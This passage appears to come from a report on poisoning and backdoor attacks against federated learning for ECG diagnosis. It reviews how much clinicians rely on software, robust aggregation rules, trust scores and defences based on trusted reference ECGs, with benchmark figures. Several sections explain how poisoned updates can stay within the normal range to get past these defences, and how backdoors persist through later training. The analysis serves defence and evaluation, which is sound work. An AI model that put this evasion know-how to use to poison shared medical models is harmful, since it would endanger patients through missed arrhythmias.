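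Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, ran a larger experiment with 15 junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 in other specialties. Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, once with no suggested diagnosis, once with one suggestion and once with four. The single suggestion was deliberately wrong on half the ECGs. The cardiology trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong suggestions and the others accepted 42.3%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Both groups accepted almost 90% of the correct suggestions, so they were judging the suggestions to some extent.

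This experiment is probably closer to poisoning than the studies of hospital records. Ordinary software tends to fail on difficult ECGs. In the Swedish study, for example, extra beats caused just over half the false readings, and several errors were hard even for a doctor to spot. A poisoned model could also fail on easy ECGs, where a doctor is more likely to object. However, the trainees had no patient histories, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep software that was wrong half the time.

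Novotny and colleagues recommend that software offer several suggested diagnoses. Doctors did well in the experiment when they had four to choose from, but one of the four was always correct. A poisoned model might leave the true diagnosis off the list.

A wrong computer reading can also change treatment even when it doesn't change the doctor's interpretation of the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave residents a single ECG, with or without a false computer reading. The case concerned ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, not an arrhythmia. The false reading had no measurable effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. A hospital that only counted corrected reports would miss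 this effect.

Doctors can come to trust software more even when it is often wrong. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to read 20 ECGs with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Its first five answers were all correct. By the end, the residents' trust in AI had risen significantly, while the specialists' had not changed significantly. The residents had some reason for this, because the simulated AI was more accurate than the average reader. A poisoned model could gain trust in the same way, especially one with a backdoor that leaves its ordinary answers correct.

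Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions, judging by a study of mammograms (breast X-rays). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a supposed AI system that was right on the first ten images and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

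However, most clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said they didn't trust the ECG software they already use, and some had learned during training to ignore it. They would be harder for a poisoned model to mislead. This protection may weaken as the software improves. The editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* argues that people may rely too much on a tool that is usually right.

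Doctors seem to change computer readings of ECGs less often than they used to. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the computer-generated drafts and final reports of 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Doctors changed 42.2% of the drafts in 2011–12 but only 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues think better software may explain the decline. Doctors may also have become more willing to accept the software's readings, and a count of edits can't distinguish between these explanations.

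Doctors at Cedars-Sinai caught some omissions, so someone who reads the whole of a short ECG can evidently notice rhythms that the software failed to report. The doctors added a term for an abnormal rhythm 6,589 times and deleted one 4,971 times. Some of these edits probably replaced one rhythm with another, since changing "atrial fibrillation" to "atrial flutter" counts as one deletion and one addition.

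Correcting individual reports might not reveal that a model had been poisoned. In the 10,000-ECG example, the cut in sensitivity adds 40 missed cases. If doctors corrected them all, a hospital that normally edits 18.4% of its reports would edit 18.8%. The cut in specificity adds 686 false alarms and could raise the figure to 25.3%, slightly below the rate at Cedars-Sinai in 2021–22. To see the change, a hospital would have to monitor the errors for each diagnosis after release.

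Human review helps most when the doctor reads the ECG before seeing the computer's label. If a trigger makes the model report "normal", a cardiologist can still see that the P waves are missing. Repeating the ECG is a weaker check if the same model reads it. A movement artefact may be gone the second time, but a poisoned model is likely to make the same mistake again. A second opinion from another hospital in the federation is also a weaker check if its doctors rely on the shared model.

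### Where nobody reviews the ECG

Long recordings from portable monitors contain far more data than doctors can read, so companies employ technicians to search them first. AI could replace these technicians. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested this with DeepRhythmAI on recordings from 14,606 patients, who wore a monitor for 14 days on average. Panels of cardiologists judged a sample of the episodes that the AI or the technicians had found:

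| | AI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for ventricular tachycardia of at least 10 seconds | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Positive predictive value for the same | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Sensitivity for atrial fibrillation of at least 30 seconds | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Positive predictive value for the same | 82.3% | 88.9% |

Johnson and colleagues propose that a doctor confirm only the episodes that the AI selects, so no health professional would see most of the recording. The doctor could reject false alarms but would never see an episode that the AI missed. A moderate rise in false alarms for ventricular tachycardia might not arouse suspicion, because almost three in four ventricular tachycardia alarms are already false.

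Some services keep technicians but limit what they review. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a screening trial, participants wore an ECG patch, an algorithm from the company iRhythm searched the recordings, and iRhythm technicians classified the candidate findings. The trial's own team didn't reread the ECGs, and the trial required no further test to confirm atrial fibrillation. The technicians could correct a false finding, but they probably wouldn't see an episode the algorithm had missed.

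Such a gap can last for years. Philips runs a service in the United States that monitors patients' heart rhythms at home. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, a software fault kept some ECG events from reaching the service's technicians between July 2022 and July 2024. The events included episodes of atrial fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia that an algorithm had already identified and that should have gone to the patients' doctors. Philips wrote to customers in December 2024. The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem, though a report doesn't prove that the fault caused the harm.

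A disabled analysis step caused the failure, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), which lists 41,282 affected customers. Nobody had attacked the system or poisoned a model, but doctors never heard about their patients' arrhythmias, and a poisoned model could have the same result. Hospital alarms can also fail silently. RecallCheck, a recall database, lists a Philips wearable hospital monitor with a setting that stopped ECG alarms from reaching the central station.

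Relying only on human readers would not necessarily be safer. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, technicians missed more than a third of the longer episodes of ventricular tachycardia. Poisoning would have to cut the AI's sensitivity from 98.0% to below 64.4% before the AI missed more of these episodes than the technicians did. But an attacker could choose which patients' arrhythmias the model misses, whereas the technicians' misses probably have many unrelated causes, such as fatigue.

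## Can the server spot poisoned updates by comparing hospitals with one another?

The server can't see a hospital's ECGs, but it can compare the hospital's update with the others. Robust aggregation rules use this comparison to limit how far one update can move the shared model. They work best when the poisoned updates are extreme and the honest hospitals are similar. An attacker whose updates stay within the normal range can often evade these rules, and an honest hospital with unusual patients can lose its influence on the model.

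Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious site that knows the other updates can make a weighted average equal any value it chooses. Changing the weights prevents this only if the malicious site's weight is zero, and the server would first have to know which site is malicious.

### Five rules, five hospitals

In the earlier example, four honest hospitals sent changes of 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12 in one parameter, and a malicious hospital of the same size sent −0.90. The mean is −0.10, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

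The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The five values in order are −0.90, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12, so the median is 0.09. It would still be 0.09 if the attacker sent −900. The median always lies within the range of the honest values when n > 2f, where n is the number of sites and f is the number of attackers, so with five hospitals it can tolerate two attackers.

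The trimmed mean discards the b highest and b lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (1 / (n − 2b)) Σ x₍ᵢ₎, for i = b + 1 to n − b

Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest value and x₍ₙ₎ the highest. With b = 1, the server drops −0.90 and 0.12 and averages 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11, which gives 0.093. The operators must set b in advance to at least the number of attackers. With five hospitals, b = 2 leaves only the median.

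Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved how accurate these two rules are when all sites draw the same number of records, r, from the same population. If a share α of the sites is malicious, the trimmed mean's error on a well-behaved training problem is of the order of

α/√r + 1/√(nr)

The 1/√(nr) term is sampling error, and α/√r is the error the attackers add. With one attacker among five hospitals, and ignoring constants, the attacker adds a little under half as much error as sampling does, however many records each hospital has. No rule can do much better. But the guarantee assumes that all the hospitals draw their patients from the same population, which isn't true of real hospitals.

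Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. It scores each update by its squared distance to its closest neighbours:

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

The server adopts only the update with the lowest score. With five hospitals and one assumed attacker, each score uses two neighbours. In the example, 0.09 and 0.11 both score 0.0005, while −0.90 scores 1.94. The server breaks the tie by choosing the hospital that comes first on its list, here the one that sent 0.09. Krum leaves distant updates out of each score because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. One would send an extreme update to shift the centre of the group, and the other would send an update at the new centre, which the server would adopt.

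Krum needs at least 2f + 3 hospitals to tolerate f attackers, so it can tolerate one attacker among five hospitals, two among seven, and none among four. The proof also requires the honest updates to be close together. With five hospitals and one attacker, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than 24% of that gradient's length. The four honest values in the example meet this condition, since they typically lie 0.016 from their mean of 0.10, or 16%. The condition gets harder to meet as training nears its end, because the gradient shrinks while the differences between hospitals remain.

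Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Keeping four of the five updates gives 0.10 in the example. Engineers often prefer it to Krum, although the first proof that it is robust appeared only in 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning* by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues. Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, needs 4f + 3 sites to withstand f attackers, or seven hospitals for one attacker.

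Norm clipping keeps every update but shrinks the large ones. The norm, ‖x‖, is an update's overall length, and M is the longest the server accepts:

clipped update = x / max(1, ‖x‖/M)

If the limit M is 0.12, the server shrinks −0.90 to −0.12 and the average becomes 0.056, so the parameter moves in the right direction but only 56% as far as it should. The operators don't need to know how many attackers there are, but each attacker keeps some influence. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows M and sends updates just within it. A tighter limit can make the model less accurate. In their word-prediction experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and added noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its ordinary task.

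Centred clipping, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), measures each update from a reference point, v, usually the previous round's combined update, and limits how far any site can pull away from it:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

With v = 0.10 and a radius τ of 0.05, the server counts the attacker's pull of −1.00 as −0.05, and the result is 0.09. The honest sites also send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, instead of the latest gradient alone:

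mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

Momentum with β = 0.9 shrinks random variation between rounds to about 23% of its original size, so a small but steady push in one direction is easier to see. It doesn't shrink lasting differences between hospitals, such as a different mix of patients.

### When the outlier is an arrhythmia centre

Now suppose all five hospitals are honest and the fifth is a specialist arrhythmia centre. Its patients have rhythms the others rarely see, and its training produces a change of 0.40.

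| Rule | Malicious hospital sends −0.90 | Arrhythmia centre sends 0.40 | Attackers tolerated among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Median | 0.09 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.093 | 0.107 | 1 |
| Krum | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Multi-Krum, four kept | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Norm clipping at 0.12 | 0.056 | 0.104 | No fixed number |
| Centred clipping, radius 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 2 |

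Krum and Multi-Krum discard the centre's update, just as they did when the fifth hospital was malicious, so they return the same values in both cases. The median would be 0.11 whether the centre sent 0.13 or 400. Clipping lets the centre contribute, but only as much as a slightly unusual hospital would.

The loss mainly affects patients with the conditions the centre specializes in. Suppose the federation has 100 recordings of a rare arrhythmia, 60 at the centre and 10 at each of the other hospitals. If Multi-Krum drops the centre in every round, the model learns from only 40 of them. Krum uses only 10 in any one round. Overall accuracy would hardly change, and the patients most affected might be those at the ordinary hospitals, whose doctors seldom see the condition and need the software's help more.

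No ECG study in this literature has measured that loss directly, but other medical data provide good evidence. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested robust rules on heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer survival data from six regions and skin-lesion images from six centres, keeping the data's natural divisions. On the skin images, with no attacker present, balanced accuracy (the model's average sensitivity across lesion types) was 49.6% with a plain mean, 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum. Multi-Krum scored 48.0% but gave one of the six centres no influence.

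The hospitals that lost influence weren't always small. On the heart records, the median gave Switzerland, with only 30 training patients, about half of an equal share of the influence. On the skin images, it did the same to the largest centre, which held 53.4% of the data. These rules reduce a hospital's influence when its updates are far from the others, whatever its size. Removing outliers can also improve accuracy. The median raised accuracy on the heart records from 70.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%. Centred clipping barely reduced accuracy on any of the three datasets.

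*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting results for each site as well as for the whole federation. Site-level results matter especially for a specialist centre, which has little reason to join if the server ignores its updates.

### Giving large hospitals more weight

If a robust rule weights hospitals by their number of records, as FedAvg does, one large hospital can control the result. A weighted median, for example, orders the values and takes the one at which the running total of the weights reaches half of the overall total, so the result is always the value from a hospital that holds more than half the records, if there is one.

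On the skin images, the weighted median copied the largest centre's update in every round, which Malkani calls a dictatorship. The other five centres lost almost nothing by leaving the federation. When the largest centre turned malicious, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing. A weighted median would also ignore the two smaller of Dege and Hoog Antink's three ECG collections, because the largest has more than half the recordings. A hospital could gain the same control by exaggerating its record count, a possibility Malkani leaves out.

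The server is safer if it counts hospitals equally when choosing which updates to keep and applies the weights afterwards. When Malkani did this with the trimmed mean, an attack by the largest centre reduced performance by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 25.1 for the weighted median.

Those figures exclude the loss of the malicious centre's honest data, which Malkani measured by training without that centre. With the equal-weight median, trimmed mean and centred clipping, losing the data reduced performance by 7.5 to 10.4 points, while the attack itself reduced it by only 2.3 to 3.8. A hospital that saw only the combined fall might wrongly conclude that its defence had failed. The rules were less useful in the smallest federation. Accuracy on the heart records was 64.1% to 65.0% with the equal-weight rules and 64.3% with a plain mean, averaged over the attacks and over which hospital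 was malicious. Malkani used simple linear models, so these effects may differ in size for the neural networks that read ECGs.

### Attacks that look normal

All these rules target updates that are far from the rest. An attacker who can estimate the spread of the honest updates can stay inside it. Suppose the malicious hospital in the example sends 0.084 instead of its honest value of 0.10. The mean falls from 0.10 to 0.097, while the median falls further, from 0.10 to 0.09. Krum adopts 0.084 because it now has the closest neighbours. One such shift is trivial, but the attacker can push every parameter in a harmful direction in every round.

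A robust rule can therefore make this kind of attack worse. In Malkani's heart-disease test, the attack lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when the server used the median and by 0.3 points when it used a plain mean. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) reports a similar result on everyday photographs with 30% of the sites malicious. Against a stealthy attack, Multi-Krum reached 38.7% accuracy and FedAvg reached 68.1%. Against large random noise, FedAvg fell to 9.4%, about the level of guessing, while RFA, a rule that finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, reached 72.6%. Each of the existing rules in the comparison failed against at least one attack.

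Backdoored updates can pass these comparisons because the attacker wants the model to keep reading ordinary ECGs correctly, so each update mostly trains the model for the same task as an honest one. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) notes that backdoored and honest updates are usually similar in size, and that all updates get smaller as training nears its end. The paper's filter instead checks how each update's direction lines up with the current model, and whether the update's largest changes have the same signs as those of most other sites. Uneven data makes this harder too, because honest updates then vary more in direction.

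The most worrying medical result comes from *Multi-Patch Grid Attack* (2026), which tested a backdoor on brain-tumour MRI scans in a federation of ten sites. The backdoor worked on 94.13% of triggered scans, while the model classified 86.13% of ordinary scans correctly. None of ten defences met the paper's standard for success, which included an attack success rate below 40% and ordinary accuracy above 85%. That standard is strict, since a defence that removed the backdoor completely but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points would have failed. However, the backdoor still worked on 87% of triggered scans after 15 rounds with only honest updates.

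### What the benchmarks found

The largest comparison is by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, with even and uneven data and two training methods, for 2,040 combinations in all. The table gives averages over the attacks, training methods and data splits:

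| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, photographs | Accuracy under model poisoning, digits | Attack success under data poisoning, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.2% | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Median | 68.8% | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 61.8% | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 60.2% | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6% | 57.2% | 32.5% |
| Norm clipping | 65.4% | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Centred clipping | 61.9% | 66.8% | 74.1% |

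Without an attack, average accuracy was 71.2% on the photographs and 95.1% on the digits. Norm clipping was the best of these rules against model poisoning on digits, but it barely reduced the success of data poisoning. Krum cut the success of data poisoning by more than half, but under model poisoning on digits it gave lower accuracy than no defense. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose well from this table, though the median is a reasonable compromise.

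Uneven data weakened the defences. With one of the two training methods, the success rate of data poisoning against Krum rose from 11.7% on even data to 39.0% on uneven data. Under model poisoning with uneven data, only FLTrust, which compares each update with one trained on trusted records, kept average accuracy near 80%.

Robust rules can do worse than plain averaging (FedAvg) against simple mislabelling, the easiest attack for hospital staff. In *FedReason* (2026), three of ten sites were malicious. When they flipped labels, FedAvg kept 78.93% accuracy, while the median and trimmed mean fell to between 71% and 72% and Krum to 52.70%. When the same sites reversed the signs of their updates, FedAvg dropped to the level of guessing, while the three robust rules reached 51% to 57%. Flipped labels produce updates of fairly ordinary size, which averaging dilutes. The robust rules discard useful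 honest updates to guard against extreme ones, which this attack doesn't produce. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) cites work by Peng and colleagues, which also concluded that the plain mean withstands poisoned labels better than robust rules do when data are uneven.

This is consistent with Krum's good results against data poisoning in the larger benchmark, because six of the seven attacks behind those averages plant backdoors. Krum can also exclude attackers and still lose accuracy. In *LiBRA* (2026), Krum and Multi-Krum excluded both attackers in all 90 rounds compared for each attack, including label flipping. But Krum keeps only one update per round, so with ten sites and three attackers, it also rejects six honest sites when it excludes the attackers, which reduces accuracy.

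There is less evidence from healthcare. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) proposes a system for banks and hospitals. Accuracy was 0.84 without an attack. When a quarter of the sites were malicious, it was 0.65 to 0.68 with FedAvg and 0.767 with a trimmed mean, but adding noise to protect privacy cancelled the trimmed mean's gain.

Some of the published attacks may be weaker than they seem. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a common test system in *BackFed* because backdoor experiments differ so much in their settings. When they reviewed the code, they found that errors in the official code of several attacks had inflated the reported success. They also found that most backdoor attacks need so much extra computation that a deadline for sending updates could stop them. In a hospital federation, such a deadline might also exclude honest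 sites with slow computers, like the slowest site in Cantoro and colleagues' ECG experiment.

### Bucketing and mixing

Two methods try to make honest updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. One is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, puts them into small groups and averages each group. The rule then compares the group averages, which vary less than single updates.

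Bucketing needs more hospitals than most medical federations have. If the server splits five hospitals into two pairs and a single, one attacker contaminates one of the three groups, so the attacker's share rises from 20% to 33%. Malkani notes that bucketing is impossible with four hospitals and that six hospitals leave only three groups. Bucketing also does little to help the arrhythmia centre. If the server groups the five honest updates of 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.40 the same way, the median of the three groups is between 0.095 and 0.12, depending on the shuffle, compared with a mean of 0.16 for all five updates. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, bucketing followed by Krum was the worst defence on average against model poisoning, with 41.1% accuracy on photographs and 38.5% on digits.

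Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. With five hospitals and one assumed attacker, each average covers four updates. The four ordinary hospitals' values all become 0.10 and the malicious −0.90 becomes −0.155, so the median is 0.10, slightly better than the 0.09 without mixing. If the fifth hospital is the arrhythmia centre instead of an attacker, its 0.40 becomes 0.18 and the median is again 0.10. Mixing gives a better estimate of what most hospitals agree on, but it doesn't help a hospital that has good reason to differ.

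### Scoring a hospital over many rounds

A single round gives the server little to go on, so some methods keep a record of each site's behaviour. Badidi and Elharrouss (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI*, calculate a trust score for each hospital from three measures:

trust this round = 0.65q + 0.20b + 0.15d

Here q is high if the hospital's update points the same way as the median update, b is high if the size of its updates is steady, and d is high if the mix of diagnoses it reports is close to the federation's. To set the hospital's weight, the server averages this score with the hospital's previous one and multiplies the result by its number of records. A further factor, based on q alone, cuts the weight at once if the current update points the wrong way, but one bad round never reduces the weight to zero.

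The arrhythmia centre scores lower on d because it is a specialist. If a third of its recordings show atrial fibrillation, compared with 5% across the federation, d falls from 1 to about 0.67. With these weights, that lowers the total score by only 0.05. A dishonest hospital can avoid the penalty by reporting a normal mix of diagnoses.

Despite the title, Badidi and Elharrouss tested the method on small photographs and lines from Shakespeare, with 100 simulated sites. When 30% of the sites sent enlarged, reversed updates, the method's accuracy on the photographs was 33.4%, compared with 30.0% for the median and 5.4% for FedAvg. On Shakespeare, the median did slightly better. The history seems to have contributed little, since removing the averaging over rounds lowered accuracy on the photographs only from 36.0% to 35.6% with 20% of sites malicious, while removing the clipping lowered it to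 29.9%. At the end of training, honest sites had an average trust score of 0.64 and malicious ones 0.54, even though the attack was crude.

These are averages of three runs, which may be too few to judge small differences. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, found that one defence's lead was large and statistically significant after three runs but no longer significant after six.

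FoolsGold, an older method, uses past updates to look for sites whose updates are too similar, on the theory that one attacker controls them. This could expose a group of fake phones, but a lone malicious hospital has no partner sending similar updates. The method might also give less weight to two honest hospitals with similar patients. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, FoolsGold's average accuracy on digits under data poisoning was 49.9%, compared with 89.6% for a plain mean.

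*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) notes that a site's earlier bad updates can also keep affecting its results after it becomes honest. For example, if a hospital fixes a faulty export program and its momentum uses β = 0.9, about 35% of the old error's effect remains after ten rounds.

A long record helps to separate a steady bias from chance. If a hospital's updates are 0.016 too low in every round, and random variation is also 0.016, one round isn't enough to tell them apart. Over 25 rounds, the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.003, while the bias stays at 0.016. But the arrhythmia centre's updates also differ from the others in the same direction round after round. A low score is therefore a better reason to ask the hospital to check its labels than to cut its weight automatically. To find the cause without relying on the hospital's answer, the operators need evidence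 from outside the updates, such as ECGs whose labels they trust.

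## Does testing each update on trusted ECGs work better?

A reference set is a small collection of ECGs whose labels the server's operators trust. The server can use it to check whether an update makes the model better or worse, not just whether the update resembles those from other hospitals. In the one experiment that used ECGs from several real hospitals, a method called Bant kept an atrial fibrillation model accurate even when three of the five hospitals were malicious. But a reference set can miss errors on patients it barely covers, and it is unlikely to expose a backdoor whose trigger the operators don't know.

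### How the server scores an update

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed an early version of this test. The server applies each update to a copy of the model, measures the copy's error on the reference set and calculates a score:

score = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here x is the model's current parameters, u is the site's gradient, γ is the step size and f is the average error on the reference set. The first two terms measure how much the update reduces that error, and the last is a small penalty for long updates. The server drops the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest.

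Unlike the median or Krum, Zeno doesn't need an honest majority. In principle one honest site is enough, but the operators have to set b to at least the number of attackers, which they don't know. The server draws new reference examples each round after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to those examples.

Xie and colleagues used four reference images at a time and argued that one would be enough in theory. However, *Bant* reports a mistake in their proof. The new model depends on the reference examples, because they influence which updates the server keeps, but the proof assumes that it doesn't. Their argument is therefore weak support for testing hospital updates on only a few ECGs.

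Bant replaces the fixed number b with a weight for each hospital:

wᵢ(t) = (1 − β) wᵢ(t − 1) + β dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ, where dᵢ = max(0, f(x) − f(x − γgᵢ))

dᵢ is the amount by which hospital i's update, gᵢ, reduces the error on the reference set, or zero if the error rises. The hospital's new weight mixes its old weight with its share of the total improvement in this round. The constant β, which was 0.5 in the experiments, sets how much the latest round counts. If an update increases the error, the server leaves it out of that round's step, even if the hospital still has weight from earlier rounds.

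Suppose the reference error is 0.50 and five hospitals start with a weight of 0.20 each:

| Hospital | Error after its update | Improvement | Share of improvement | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.04 | 40% | 0.30 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 30% | 0.25 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.20 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.15 |
| E | 0.55 | 0 | 0% | 0.10, but left out this round |

Hospital E could be the attacker, and hospital D could be the arrhythmia centre from the earlier example, whose update barely improves the model for the ordinary patients in the reference set. Zeno with b = 2 would drop both hospitals (ignoring the penalty for length), while Bant would keep D with a reduced weight.

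*FLTrust* (2020) compares directions instead of errors. The server trains its own update, g₀, on the reference set and gives each site a trust score:

trust score = max(0, (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖))

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own update and averages them, weighted by their trust scores. An attacker therefore gains nothing by enlarging an update, and a reversed update usually scores zero. If five hospitals had similarities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5, their weights in the average would be about 33%, 29%, 25%, 13% and 0%.

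The server uses its own update as the standard for checking clients' updates, but leaves it out of the average because the reference set is too small to train a good model. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the 100 reference images was wrong 21% of the time, compared with 5% for the full method.

### Five hospitals and 100 public ECGs

The version of *Bant* presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 tested these methods on its ECGs from five hospitals. The reference set was 100 recordings from PTB-XL, so it came from outside the federation. The table gives the results for atrial fibrillation, with G-mean first and F1 second:

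| Method | No attack | Three hospitals flip labels | Three send random gradients | Four send reversed updates | Two send disguised updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.956 / 0.811 | 0.262 / 0.041 | 0.348 / 0.126 | 0.197 / 0.036 | 0.125 / 0.123 |
| Zeno, b = 2 | 0.921 / 0.787 | 0.014 / 0.110 | 0.163 / 0.089 | 0.102 / 0.066 | 0.010 / 0.091 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 / 0.800 | 0.952 / 0.753 | 0.617 / 0.174 | 0.061 / 0.125 | 0.017 / 0.123 |
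| Bant | 0.953 / 0.830 | 0.956 / 0.777 | 0.948 / 0.809 | 0.946 / 0.676 | 0.947 / 0.770 |

The reversed updates are the honest hospitals' average multiplied by −0.5. The disguised updates stay close enough to the others to look like ordinary variation.

Bant's G-mean barely changed under any of the attacks. FLTrust matched Bant against flipped labels but failed against the other three attacks. A round with Bant took only about 12% longer than one with no defence.

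Bant's F1 fell further than its G-mean, most of all against the reversed updates, where F1 dropped from 0.830 to 0.676. The main table omits sensitivity and specificity, so it doesn't show why. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper with a long appendix, lists both. Under that attack, Bant's sensitivity rose from 92.9% to 95.4% while its specificity fell from 97.8% to 93.9%. Among 10,000 ECGs, 200 of them with atrial fibrillation, the model would miss about 9 cases instead of 14 but raise about 598 false alarms instead of 216.

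The main table gives Safeguard, another defence in the comparison, a G-mean of 0.951 against the reversed updates. This is probably a misprint, because the appendix gives 0.110 and the main table lists an F1 of only 0.082. Bant's figures imply that about 7% of the test ECGs showed atrial fibrillation, and at that rate a G-mean of 0.951 would require an F1 of at least about 0.6.

Some of the appendix figures for failed models are doubtful too. FLTrust clearly failed against the disguised updates, but its figures don't reliably show how. Its F1 of 0.123 is what a model would score by reporting atrial fibrillation on every ECG, but the appendix lists a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 0.1%, which would give an F1 of about 0.03.

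The experiment also didn't test the most plausible attacks on a five-hospital federation, such as a backdoor or an attack by a single malicious hospital. The label flippers chose wrong labels at random, whereas an attacker who wanted to hide atrial fibrillation would change only the atrial fibrillation labels to "normal".

The comparison is a limited test of whether reference sets beat the robust rules, because those rules need an honest majority and only the attack with disguised updates had one. Under that attack, centred clipping combined with nearest-neighbour mixing scored 0.876 for G-mean and 0.594 for F1, well below Bant. The comparison didn't include the median or Krum.

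### Results that depend on the settings and the diagnosis

Zeno's poor results are partly due to the choice of b. When Molodtsov and colleagues raised b from 2 to 3, Zeno's G-mean was between 0.945 and 0.954 against all four attacks, about as good as Bant's. With b = 4, it fell to 0.735 against label flipping and to 0.860 even without an attack. Molodtsov and colleagues blame a wrong guess about the number of attackers. That can't be the whole explanation, because b = 2 matched the number of hospitals sending disguised updates and Zeno still failed. Bant's main advantage over a well-tuned Zeno is that it doesn't require anyone to guess the number of attackers.

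FLTrust's failures are harder to explain. In its original tests on handwritten digits, it withstood attacks when 90% of sites were malicious. On the hospital ECGs, its G-mean was 0.011 when three of five hospitals sent reversed updates, while plain averaging scored 0.952.

Plain averaging still worked because the attack was too weak at that share of attackers. If each honest hospital sends an update of 1 and each attacker sends −0.5, two honest hospitals and three attackers give an average of (2 − 1.5)/5 = 0.1, which moves the model in the right direction. With one honest hospital and four attackers, the average is (1 − 2)/5 = −0.2, and the model gets worse.

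FLTrust should have given the reversed updates a score of zero, unless the server's own update pointed away from the honest hospitals' updates. That could happen if the reference ECGs did not represent the hospitals' ECGs well. Poor settings are another possible explanation, since the appendix lists settings for most of the methods but not for FLTrust.

FLTrust's success against flipped labels also depended on the diagnosis. For complete left bundle branch block, its G-mean was 0.353, compared with 0.956 for Bant, and it found only a fifth of the cases. For early beats from the ventricles, FLTrust scored 0.114 and Bant 0.923, but several methods, including Bant, have identical results under label flipping and sign flipping to three decimal places, probably because someone copied one block of the table into the other.

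Other research finds that FLTrust is weaker against poisoned data than against altered updates. In *SoK*, a large benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, FLTrust lost only about 1% of accuracy to altered updates as the share of malicious sites rose from 10% to 48%, but it helped relatively little against poisoned data. *FoggyTrust* (2026), which extends FLTrust to groups of sites, was also weaker against flipped labels in tests on pictures of clothes and everyday objects. According to the paper, this happens because training on wrong labels still produces plausible updates that are consistent with one another.

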